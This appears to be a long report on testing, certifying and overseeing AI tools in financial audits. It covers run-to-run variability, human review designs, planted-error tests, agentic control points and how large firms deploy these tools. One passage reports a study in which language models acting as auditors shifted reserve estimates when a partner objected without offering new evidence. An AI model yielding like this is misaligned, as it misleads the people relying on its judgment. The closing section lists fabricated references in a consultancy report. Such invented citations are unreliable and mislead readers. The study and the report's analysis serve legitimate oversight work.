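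Overall scores can hide these changes. In *QuantEval* (2026), three models' scores on financial questions each had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across three runs. But if 50 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and another 50 change from wrong to right, the score stays the same. Researchers disagree about how much this variation matters when models measure things for statistical studies. Wang and Wang found in simulations that 97% of conclusions about statistical significance were still correct, whereas Alex Kim argues that measures from a single run can produce misleading results. The variation matters more in an audit than in such studies, because errors that cancel out across thousands of documents can still leave one client's revenue wrong.

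Consistent answers are more likely to be right, but most wrong answers are consistent too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several forms, such as with different wording or reordered options. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. But consistent answers were so much more common that they accounted for 60% of all errors. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

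To test consistency, a firm could run 50 of its test cases five times each, with the same documents, prompt, model version and settings. It should compare the decisions, figures and cited passages, and keep the full record of each run. If the tool finds a clause in four runs out of five, an auditor who runs the tool once has roughly an 80% chance of finding that clause, so the firm should average recall over the runs instead of using the best one. Running 23 problems five times still gives a sample of 23 problems.

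### Investigating failures and deciding

An average can hide a rare but severe failure, so Payzun and colleagues recommend reporting results by category along with the worst cases. The firm should trace each miss to the step that caused it, because a scanning error needs a different fix from a badly worded prompt.

Some apparent failures will turn out to be errors in the answer key. If the firm rechecks only the cases marked wrong, corrections can only raise the tool's score, so the firm should also recheck a sample of the cases marked right.

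The firm can then approve the tool, send it back for repair, reject it, or approve it for a narrower use. If all the misses were in scanned contracts, it might approve the tool only for digital ones. Because the firm would be choosing that limit after seeing the results, it should check the limit by testing the tool on new digital contracts.

The FRC says a firm may release a tool to a few teams for feedback before full approval. These teams often also carry out the alternative procedure in full, which protects the audits.

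### When to certify again

The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool:

- an update to a component or input materially changes how it performs;
- the firm wants to apply it to a materially different use;
- users observe faults;
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change;
- a certain amount of time has passed.

Payzun and colleagues would run a regression test after any change to the model, search component, prompt template or safeguards, because a firm can't tell whether an update has materially changed performance until it tests the new version. The test checks whether anything that used to work has stopped working, and it includes cases the tool handled well, known failures and high-risk scenarios. The firm should compare the versions case by case, since the overall score can hide new errors. If the new errors are serious or the score falls, the firm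 fully recertifies the tool.

To catch changes that a supplier doesn't announce, a firm can run the same small set of cases every month and look for differences beyond the usual variation between runs.

### Work the tool has already done

The FRC's guidance does not discuss audits completed with a tool that later proves faulty. Suppose an update in March cut the contract tool's recall from 95% to 85%, and the firm found out in June. On the client with 100 problem contracts, the tool would have missed 15 instead of 5, leaving a misstatement of £600,000, above performance materiality of £500,000.

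The firm should first stop teams from using the faulty version, then use the model versions and dates in its audit files to list the affected engagements. How much work a team has to redo depends on how it relied on the output. If auditors read all the source documents themselves, as with the board minutes, they may have little to redo. If the tool selected contracts for people to examine, the team can run a repaired and retested version on the contracts the faulty one left out, since people have already examined the rest. If the team used the output as evidence in itself, it has to repeat the procedure.

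The team starts with audits the partner has not yet signed, because it can still correct them before anyone relies on the opinion. For a signed audit, the partner has to judge whether the remaining evidence still supports the opinion. If it doesn't, the team must do the missing work. If that work reveals a material misstatement, the company may have to correct its published accounts.

### Checking a tool in use

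Once a tool is in use, the firm has no set of correct answers to check the tool's output against. It can see how often auditors reject the tool's flags, but it learns what the tool missed only if someone reads documents that the tool did not flag.

Finding no problems in a small sample of those documents is weak evidence that the rest are sound. In the contract example, the tool left 1,715 contracts unflagged. If an auditor read 59 of them at random and found no problems, the rest could still include more than 80 problem contracts (at 95% confidence). If the auditor read 299 and found none, the rest could include about 15, worth £600,000. A sample of 20 from each of 20 clients would give the firm 400 contracts, enough to estimate usefully how often the tool misses problems overall, but not for any one client.

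Other figures are easier to collect, such as the share of documents the tool flags, refers to a person or fails to read. A sudden fall in flags might mean the model has changed, or only that this year's clients have simpler contracts. Rerunning the fixed set of test cases helps to tell which, because those documents have not changed.

### What six large firms were doing

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the UK's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certified and monitored automated tools. It covered software for assessing risks or obtaining evidence, and most of that software was not generative AI. The firms sent their information in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots. Practice may have changed since then.

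All six firms had a process for certifying tools before release, though some had no formal written policy. They all tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable outputs. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template, while the others said they covered limitations in training and guidance where relevant. Some older tools had never been formally certified, although the firms said they had tested them at the time. The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the added risks of AI and were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible.

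Monitoring was much weaker. No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. Performance indicators were rare, and the one firm that reported against targets was tracking usage.

Firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. Two firms required that person to confirm every year whether there had been significant changes or problems. One firm also recertified every tool at least every three years. The FRC welcomed this as a backstop for stable tools, but three years is far too long for a language model that its supplier may replace several times in that period.

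The firms generally did not check that teams were using only approved and current tools. They relied instead on controls such as blocking unauthorised downloads and removing old versions from staff computers. These controls suit installed software, but they can't detect a supplier changing a model on its own servers.

The FRC encouraged firms to develop measures of how tools affect audit quality, though it did not present its observations as required controls. Weak monitoring matters more now because the regulator plans to rely more on firms' own quality management systems and carry out fewer inspections, a change that Board Agenda reported it announced in March 2026.

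## Designing the human review

Even a well-tested tool makes some errors, and how many reach the audit file depends on the people who review its output. Reviewers can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and research on auditors and accountants has found both.

### Five forms of review

A firm can have people repeat the work independently, check every answer against its source, check a sample, check only what the tool flags, or approve an agentic system's steps at control points. The table compares these options for the earlier example of 2,000 contracts, where the tool flags 285, including 95 of the 100 that have a problem. It assumes 20 minutes to read a contract, five minutes to check a cited passage, and 15 minutes for each approval.

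| Form of review | Reviewer's time | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the work independently | 667 hours | Missed problems and false alarms | Mistakes that the reviewer also makes |
| Check every answer against its source | 595 hours | Missed problems and false alarms | Problems the reviewer overlooks because the tool's answer seems right |
| Check a random sample of 100 contracts | 33 hours | Faults that affect many contracts | Errors outside the sample |
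| Read only the flagged contracts | 95 hours | False alarms | Every missed problem |
| Approve steps at five control points | 1.25 hours | Wrong instructions or missing files | Most errors in individual contracts |

Repeating the work without seeing the tool's answer is the most thorough form of review, because the answer cannot influence the reviewer. Suppose a careful reader misses 10% of problem contracts and the tool misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one problem contract in 200. But an unusual clause may lead both to make a mistake, so the real figure could be higher. Because repeating everything saves no reading time, it mainly suits a few important judgments. The FRC suggests forming an independent view of some or all of a tool's output. For example, an auditor could write their own list of risks before reading the AI-generated one.

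Checking every answer takes little time when each answer has a source. If a reviewer needs two minutes to compare an extracted delivery date with the contract, checking 600 dates takes 20 hours. But the tool cannot cite a passage to show that a contract has no refund clause, so someone would have to read all 1,715 unflagged contracts to check them. That reading accounts for 572 of the 595 hours in the table.

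A sample measures the error rate but corrects few of the errors. If 24 of the 600 delivery dates are wrong, a random check of 60 will find two or three on average and leave more than 20 in the table. There is about an 8% chance that it will find none. When a sample turns up errors, the team has to correct them, find their cause and extend the check.

An auditor who reads only the 285 flagged contracts cannot find any that the tool wrongly left unflagged. Similarly, if a tool refers only its low-confidence answers to a person, nobody sees the mistakes in its high-confidence answers. The firm therefore still needs the random sample of unflagged contracts that it uses to monitor the tool.

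### Auditors who distrust good advice

Several experiments have found that auditors give too little weight to evidence from a computer, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. The best known appears in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives results for 170 audit seniors at the four largest firms, who had about four years of experience on average.

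Each senior worked on the same imaginary bank, whose allowance for bad loans appeared too low. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The researchers told some seniors that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists and told others that the same evidence came from its AI system. They also varied how the bank's managers had valued the property securing the loans. The seniors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's earnings.

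| How managers valued the property | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of loan officers | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When managers used a systematic method, the adjustment was 43% smaller if the contradictory evidence came from AI, but the source made no significant difference when managers relied on loan officers' judgment. The auditors seem to have discounted the AI system mainly when management's case looked rigorous, although details in both versions gave them reason to suspect bias.

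The 43% figure makes the finding look more secure than it is. The researchers excluded 29 participants who misremembered details of the case, and the combined effect of source and method was not statistically significant when all 199 were included. Only 4% of the seniors had used AI on an audit, and the experiment predates ChatGPT. It is good evidence that aversion can affect an audit judgment, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is now.

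The quality of the explanation also matters. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) found signs of algorithm aversion when a specialist's explanation was less specific, because auditors then thought less deeply about the evidence.

More recent work suggests that some auditors distrust AI because it threatens their sense of competence. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI. Those who had just reflected on their weakest skills, often digital ones, discounted the advice, even though the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every version. Auditors who had reflected on their strongest skills did not discount it, and in a second experiment they gave it more weight than a neutral group did. That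 extra weight would help if the advice were right but could do harm if it were wrong.

Clients may trust AI more than auditors do. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when that figure came from an AI system than when it came from a person. An auditor therefore can't treat a client's acceptance of an AI-supported adjustment as evidence that the adjustment is right.

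### Accountants who accept bad advice

The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of over-reliance. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as an incorrect lease date, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer who checks every flag carefully can still make many errors of omission.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' impressions of a data analytics tool's sophistication biased their judgments. The researchers attributed this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been paying too little attention to signs of misstatement.

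Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. The firms used software that suggested a category for each transaction and gave a confidence score. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants still tended to follow the software when it suggested different categories for an uncertain transaction. In the survey, 62% worried about errors in AI output, so worry alone does not seem enough to make people check.

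Senior accountants stepped in more often when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept answers it had marked as uncertain, according to Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*. But less experienced accountants may also ignore good suggestions, Choi and Xie say in a passage quoted by CFO Dive. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes their finding that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which require more judgment.

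Choi and Xie also found that accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. In their small pilot experiment, participants randomly assigned AI help categorised accounts faster and more accurately than those without. The survey and field results are weaker evidence of causation than the pilot because more capable firms may have adopted AI sooner. The firms' ledgers also became 12% more detailed, but a detailed ledger can still have payments in the wrong account. All of this work was bookkeeping, where mistakes are usually easier to see than in audit judgments.

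The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of automation bias in aviation and medical diagnosis. The strength and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Telling every reviewer to be more sceptical might stop a junior accountant from accepting a doubtful category, but it might also encourage an audit senior to dismiss sound evidence against a client's estimate. A firm therefore needs to measure both kinds of mistake.

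### What helps reviewers

A reviewer has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The FRC says accounting expertise may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. For the board-minutes tool, the FRC suggests a reviewer who understands the company, since that person is more likely to notice that a summary omits a dispute. Reviewers also need enough time. If a firm allows ten minutes to check a summary of board minutes that take two hours to read, the reviewer will not have time to look for omissions.

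Reviewers are less likely to over-rely on AI if they decide before seeing its answer, according to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure for accountants based on this idea. The accountant records an independent estimate, then sees the AI output with its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and writes a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted or rejected. They have not tested whether accountants make better judgments this way. They also warn that mandatory checks can become a formality, and that accountants may be reluctant to abandon a mistaken first estimate.

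Asking auditors for a range and their main reasons can limit anchoring. An auditor estimating a bad-debt allowance might write "£1.8 million to £2.2 million, because late payments have doubled" before seeing the tool's answer. If the tool then gives £1.2 million because a large customer has since paid, the auditor can check the payment instead of defending a single number.

Explanations can increase or reduce over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A tool should therefore show the source passage next to the answer, with the column heading and unit visible, instead of adding a paragraph about why the answer is right. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool at a large German audit firm that links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure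 requirements, so auditors can move back and forth between them.

Reviewers should also know how the tool usually fails. If testing showed that most wrong figures came from the wrong column, a reviewer can check the column first. The FRC's board-minutes example requires a closer look at points that conflict with the auditor's understanding of the company or affect the risk assessment. This is a sensible use of time, but wrong answers that match what the auditor already believes get less attention, so a few randomly chosen points should get the same closer look.

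In experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, the way a firm described an AI system's ability to adapt influenced how much users trusted and relied on it, according to the Gies College of Business (2025). Telling reviewers a tool's measured error rates for a task during training is likely to guide them better than calling the tool advanced.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the tool's output. Counting corrections does not give this share, because the firm does not know how many errors the reviewers missed. To run the test, someone takes outputs with known correct answers, puts errors in some of them, and gives them to reviewers who do not know where the errors are. The safest material is a copy of work from a completed audit. If the firm uses live work, it must keep a list of the planted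 errors and remove every one before anybody relies on the output.

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 90%. If the tool gets 4% of answers wrong, the residual error would be 0.8% at the measured rate, about 1.5% at the lower end of the interval, and about 0.4% at the upper end. Catching 96 of 120 would give the same detection rate with a narrower interval of about 72% to 86%.

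The planted errors need to resemble the tool's real ones. The 24 catches might break down like this:

| Type of error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 10 | 10 |
| Distorted statement | 10 | 9 |
| Omitted matter | 10 | 5 |

If omissions make up 60% of the tool's real errors and the other two types 20% each, the detection rate in practice would be 68%. That figure is uncertain, because catching five of ten omissions is consistent with a true rate from 24% to 76%. The firm should plant more errors of the types that matter most.

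The firm should also spread the errors across reviewers and documents. If it gives thirty errors to one experienced manager, it learns little about how well its other reviewers do. Several errors in one document are not independent, since a reviewer who notices the first will probably read the rest of the document more carefully.

The same test can measure undue distrust, because it also contains correct answers. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 figures, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers correct 32, leaving eight errors. If the reviewers also change 1% of the 960 correct figures to wrong ones, they add about ten errors, for a total of about 18. The residual error formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add, so a firm that measures only the detection rate would expect eight errors, less than half the actual number.

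### When errors become rare

A reviewer who has checked 200 citations and found them all correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so reviewers may check a more accurate tool's output less carefully.

Suppose a firm improves its tool and the tool's error rate falls from 4% to 1%. If reviewers still catch 80% of errors, the error rate after review falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. If they now catch only 50%, it falls to 0.5%. If they catch only 20%, it stays at 0.8%, and the better tool has not improved the final work.

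Planted-error tests can hide this problem. If a firm plants 30 errors among 300 answers, one answer in ten is wrong, and the reviewer soon learns to look for errors. To test reviewers at an error rate of 1%, the firm would need to spread the 30 errors over 3,000 answers, probably across many people and several months. This test would take longer but be closer to normal work.

Reviewers who know that errors may be planted could also be more careful than usual. That would bias a one-off test, but it is an advantage if the firm plants errors all year, because the extra care becomes part of normal review. The firm should tell staff in advance that it plants errors and give them feedback soon afterwards. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, reviewers may start rejecting correct answers to be safe.

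### The cost of full review

Checking everything sometimes removes the time saved by using AI. The time saved is the time the task would take without the tool, minus the time spent reviewing the output and correcting its errors. The board-minutes tool, for example, saves little or no time because the auditor still reads the minutes in full.

Other tasks are much quicker to check than to do. Suppose finding and copying each of 20 figures for a debt note takes five minutes, and checking each against a cited passage takes one. Checking all 20 would take 20 minutes, compared with 100 to find and copy them by hand. The research on explanations suggests that reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on a model when its output is easy to check, which gives a firm a second reason to start with tasks like this one.

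Reading the 285 flagged contracts and a random 100 of the rest takes about 128 hours, some 540 hours less than reading all 2,000. But a few problem contracts will go unread, and the firm has to decide whether its other tests of revenue make that acceptable.

Dividing a task can also reduce the time needed for review. Huang and colleagues distinguish work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating from work that requires choosing between defensible views. When auditors judge whether a company can stay in business, extracting the date and amount of a loan is the first kind of work, and deciding whether a manager's email is credible evidence of new financing is the second. The reviewer can check the loan terms against the agreement and save the slower, independent assessment for the email.

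If no such division works and a proper review takes longer than doing the task, the firm should not use the tool for that task. Shortening the review to make the tool look worthwhile would leave more errors undetected.

### Where reviewers get their experience

Auditors have traditionally learned to recognise an unusual contract by reading many ordinary ones early in their careers. If a tool reads the ordinary ones instead, a firm may eventually run short of people who can tell when the tool is wrong. Choi and Xie found that junior staff were more likely to accept uncertain answers, which makes this concern more serious.

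In a November 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, George Botic, acting chair of the audit regulator PCAOB, warned that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than human in the loop. He cited research in which students who used language models made less mental effort and reasoned less well than students who used ordinary search. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, reports that a PCAOB publication on conversations with audit committee chairs mentioned the risk that new auditors will struggle to learn how to challenge AI responses.

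There is little direct evidence from audits. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, proposed two experiments in which auditors either work on a bank's loan-loss allowance themselves or prompt AI to do it. They predict that using AI will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgment on the next task, even if that task is not automated. The proposal contains no results.

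Choi and Xie found that AI users spent less time on data entry and more on communication and quality assurance. This could let junior staff do harder, more interesting work sooner, but having the time does not by itself give a new auditor the knowledge to do that work well.

Many auditors already limit what junior staff may do with AI. In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, respondents generally trusted first-year staff to use it only for administration, gathering and summarising information, and reviewing data for patterns. They also trusted second- and third-year staff to use it for first drafts and technical research. Summarising may be riskier for beginners than it appears, because someone who has read few board minutes will struggle to tell what a summary has left out.

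The random sample of unflagged contracts is a partial solution. Junior auditors could read those 100 contracts without the tool, and an experienced colleague could check some of their work. This would help the firm estimate how much the tool misses and give staff practice with ordinary contracts. Planted errors can add practice with unusual ones, particularly if reviewers see the correct answers afterwards. Neither replaces wider experience, such as questioning a client's managers in person. Both take time that a firm focused on short-term savings may not want to spend, but a firm that stops training reviewers will still have to rely on their judgment later.

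### Control points for agentic systems

Control points let a person catch an agentic system's early mistakes before later steps build on them. The FRC gives examples of when a control point might occur: when an intermediate result is ready, when the system is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. At each point, a person may approve the next step, choose a different step or stop the system.

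In the earlier debt example, the best place for a control point is after the agent lists the debts due in 2027 and before it looks for the company's repayment plans. In a few minutes, a reviewer can compare the list with the debt note and spot a loan assigned to the wrong year. Another control point should come before any action that is hard to undo, such as emailing a customer to confirm the terms of a contract.

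The reviewer should see the original question, the result so far with its sources, and what the agent plans to do next. If the screen shows only "step 3 complete" and an "approve" button, the reviewer has nothing to judge. The FRC warns that people may also make poor decisions at control points if they do not understand the task, lack technical knowledge or show automation bias.

Adding control points does not always improve control. If an agent stops ten times for each of 40 contracts, the reviewer has to make 400 decisions and is unlikely to study each one. The FRC's contract tool avoids this by stopping only when the extraction or evaluation of a term is uncertain. But a mistake made with high confidence never triggers a stop, so the firm should add some stops at random or at fixed stages.

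### Who may override the tool

When a reviewer disagrees with a tool and asks it to think again, a changed answer does not confirm that the reviewer was right. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, shows why. Wang had models act as a senior audit associate and estimate reserves for an imaginary manufacturer. Wang then sent a follow-up message saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low, without giving any new evidence. The study tested 12 combinations of model and settings, with 9,050 responses to follow-up messages.

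An objection from the engagement partner significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 combinations. Objections from a fellow associate and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high and in every trial when the partner called it too low. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their estimates less often, and almost always toward the more cautious figure.

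The models were better at resisting pressure from the client. In the trials, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered an estimate because the company's chief financial officer called it too high. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models sometimes did. The experiment used one fictional client and a single objection per trial, so repeated objections might have more effect.

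Wang recommends that a tool change its judgment only when someone supplies new evidence, that firms decide who may challenge it, and that they test how it responds to pressure before release. A firm should also keep the client's staff from sending instructions to the auditor's tool, since a model that keeps its judgment after one objection may still change it after the next.

Reviewers must still be able to overrule the tool, because the engagement partner remains responsible for the audit. They should record each override under their own name, with a written reason and a reference to the evidence, and leave the tool's original answer in the file. Any reviewer could be free to investigate further than the tool suggests. Dismissing a warning about a possible misstatement needs more control, because the experiment by Commerford and colleagues suggests that auditors may give such warnings too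 little weight when management's case looks strong. If the amount is large, a second person should agree before the team drops the warning. The firm can later re-examine a sample of overrides to learn how often the reviewer and the tool were each right.

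## How audit firms and reporting companies have deployed these tools

The four largest audit firms (EY, KPMG, PwC and Deloitte) have built language models into the main software their auditors use. The firms describe the tools' tasks in some detail but have published little about how often the tools make mistakes. Companies that draft their filings with AI have published even less.

### The position in 2024

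For their July 2024 report on generative AI, PCAOB staff spoke mainly to larger firms, which together audited most of the US market by value. These firms used the technology mainly for administration and research, and some were designing tools that recorded the sources of each answer. The firms did not see the PCAOB's standards as an obstacle to expanding their use of it.

Some firms had left their supervision policies unchanged. Whoever used the tool was responsible for the result, and supervisors had to review it as diligently as work done without AI. This makes clear who is accountable, but the same diligence may catch fewer omissions by a model than by a trainee, because a supervisor can ask a trainee which pages of a contract they didn't get to.

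### What the tools do now

KPMG added generative AI to Clara, its audit platform, in the same month as the PCAOB staff's report. CFO Brew (2024) described an assistant that helped auditors review documents. In April 2025, KPMG released agents for expense vouching and the search for unrecorded liabilities, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants. Expense vouching means checking recorded expenses against invoices and other documents.

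Thomas Mackenzie, who is responsible for audit technology at KPMG in the US, explained the expense test in an interview with Zaki. The agent identifies which expenses need testing, reads the supporting documents, extracts the dates and amounts, runs the comparison and writes the working paper. The auditor then reviews the outcome.

Mackenzie did not explain how much of the outcome the auditor has to check. Suppose the agent tests 200 expenses and reports three differences. An auditor who checks only those three is relying on the agent's output as evidence for the other 197. If the company recorded £9,100 for an invoice of £1,900, and the agent misread the invoice as £9,100, the agent would not report a difference. The auditor could find the error only by opening invoices the agent had passed.

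PwC has a similar tool called Evidence Match, which compares information in two records. PwC showed eight tools to reporters in October 2025 and described using Evidence Match to test payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC’s ‘next generation’ audit* (2025). Some of the eight were in use and others were in pilots. ChatNational, a chatbot that answers questions about accounting and auditing guidance, had been in use for a year.

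Deloitte's first tools mostly helped auditors find information and draft documents. Deloitte (2025) announced in July 2025 that its platform, Omnia, could review audit documentation and suggest improvements, answer questions about draft financial statements, summarise information across documents and write first drafts of accounting memos. It was still developing a tool to find risks in outside information. In June 2026, Deloitte (2026) connected its new and existing agents into one network that can carry out whole workflows. Consulting.ca's *Deloitte upgrades its Omnia audit platform* (2026) lists data extraction and evidence analysis among the network's tasks. These would bring Omnia closer to what KPMG's agents do.

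In April 2026, EY (2026) announced that it was putting agents into Canvas, the platform it uses for 160,000 audits, but did not list their tasks. Claw Times, a little-known news site and so a weak source, reported that EY started with four agents: a general assistant and three others that searched and summarised documentation and handled administrative tasks. It said EY planned to add agents for reviewing working papers and documenting reconciliations later. If that list is right, EY's first agents were mainly tools for finding information and drafting text. The 160,000 figure counts every audit on the platform, so it doesn't show how many have used an agent for an audit procedure.

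### Has full testing replaced sampling?

Microsoft's *KPMG is redefining the audit with agentic AI using Azure* (2025) claims that at KPMG "whole-dataset analysis has replaced traditional sampling." KPMG itself more cautiously describes whole-population analysis as a way to find patterns that sampling alone may miss and to direct testing to riskier areas. Mackenzie also spoke of sampling as current practice and full testing as a possibility. KPMG's account is more credible because Microsoft was promoting the cloud services that Clara runs on.

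Mackenzie compared sampling to dropping a bucket in a river, and full testing to placing a filter across it that catches everything. But full testing catches everything only if the tool's recall is 100%.

### Plans for agents that run the whole audit

EY expects its AI agents to support all audit activities by 2028. PwC's Shawn Panson told reporters that an AI-integrated process covering the whole audit would be "in place for calendar 2026 audits", and added, "That's our hope." Auditors will finish most of those audits in early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether PwC has succeeded.

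Other PwC documents describe a slower rollout. On a page about its newer tools, PwC still describes the agent platform as in development. PwC Australia reported a pilot on five audit clients and planned full use by 2028.

KPMG planned to pilot "orchestration agents" from the summer of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026). These agents choose other agents for a task and start the next steps themselves. KPMG intended to use them to audit revenue and physical assets such as equipment and warehouses. They add a new kind of mistake, because an orchestration agent might choose the wrong test and still get back a complete, tidy working paper. A reviewer would have to check whether the audit needed that test, as well as whether the figures agreed.

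In August 2026, AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, wrote of AI-integrated audits, "This is no longer a pilot phase." That description is fair for AI research assistants and KPMG's expense agents, but premature for systems that direct a whole audit.

### What the firms disclose about testing and review

All four firms say in general terms that people remain in charge of the work. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers*, for example, describes professionals "directing, supervising, and reviewing the work". None of the documents in this table gives an error rate for an audit task.

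| Firm | Most demanding use described | Testing described | Human role described |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Agents that test expenses and write the working paper | A pilot, then limited use, then wider release | Guide the agent, review outcomes and apply judgment |
| PwC | Matching records in tests of account balances | Accuracy for yes-or-no tools; helpfulness and speed for many others | Direct, supervise and review |
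| Deloitte | Extracting data and analysing evidence | Development under the firm's own AI governance framework | Supervise and validate |
| EY | Agents in all phases of the audit, without a list of tasks | "Extensive and successful testing and piloting" | Judgment and scepticism |

PwC's distinction between kinds of tool is sensible, because someone can mark Evidence Match's answers right or wrong, while a research assistant may be useful even if some of its suggestions don't help. But speed is a poor measure for a tool that summarises contracts, because leaving out a clause makes a summary quicker to read.

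PwC (2026) published one accuracy claim, though not for an audit procedure. In February it announced an agent for large spreadsheets with "up to 3x higher accuracy". A threefold improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%, and "up to" suggests this was the best result, not the average.

KPMG promotes Clara as a "glass-box" system whose agents document their reasoning at every step. Such a record helps a reviewer see which documents an agent used and where it went wrong, but the reviewer still needs the original document, such as an invoice, to check the answer.

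PwC Australia's *AI-native audit* promises rigorous accuracy tests and says the firm can upgrade each component "seamlessly". The firm still has to retest the tool after each upgrade, even if the upgrade doesn't interrupt auditors' work.

These documents are also marketing. EY and Deloitte used their 2026 announcements to promote services that help clients govern or check their own AI. In November the FRC warned audit firms not to overhype their AI to sell clients additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

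### Companies that draft filings with AI

In 2024, companies told PCAOB staff that they were introducing generative AI in operations and customer service before using it in financial reporting. Some ran new tools alongside existing processes before relying on them. Others were testing individual uses to find out what controls they would need, and worried that inconsistent output would be hard to audit.

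ON Semiconductor, a chipmaker, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and other business technology, have since gone much further, using AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. The Trusted Professional's *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* reported this, citing a Wall Street Journal article. Thad Trent, ON Semiconductor's chief financial officer, said, "Now, we're getting to the point of: Write the whole section for me." HPE also uses AI more widely in its finance department, according to Estrada's *HPE turns finance into the front line of enterprise AI* (2026).

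Executives at both companies reportedly check the draft by editing it. Editing improves the text but doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with the company's records. If a model copies last year's sentence about a credit line that has since expired, the executive will probably accept it because they approved the same sentence a year ago. To find the mistake, someone has to open the loan agreement or ask the treasury team.

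Both companies may well do this as part of their disclosure controls, but an investor can't tell, because a 10-K doesn't normally identify which paragraphs a model drafted or who checked them.

Auditors see some of this material before investors do. Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the accounting firm MHA, said in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations, summaries and papers on how to account for a transaction. MHA had not seen a widespread increase in deliberately falsified data. But a paper written in good faith can still be wrong, and if the auditor reviews it with a similar model, both models may make the same mistake. The auditor should therefore read the underlying contract before the company's paper.

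### Deloitte Australia's assurance report

A 2025 failure at Deloitte Australia is unusually well documented because the client later released its correspondence. Deloitte was conducting an assurance review of a government IT system, not a financial statement audit.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024, according to the Department of Finance. Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government can penalise welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that Deloitte examined whether the rules coded into the system could be traced to law and policy.

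Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. Fortune (2025) and Newsday (2025) put its publication in July, but the department announced the release on 14 August. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed false references and alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors. Rishniw forwarded the list to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer the same day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The table includes the errors on that list and one that Deloitte later corrected.

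| Error | Check that would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, cited on six pages | Looking up the titles |
| An article attributed to Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist | Looking up the title |
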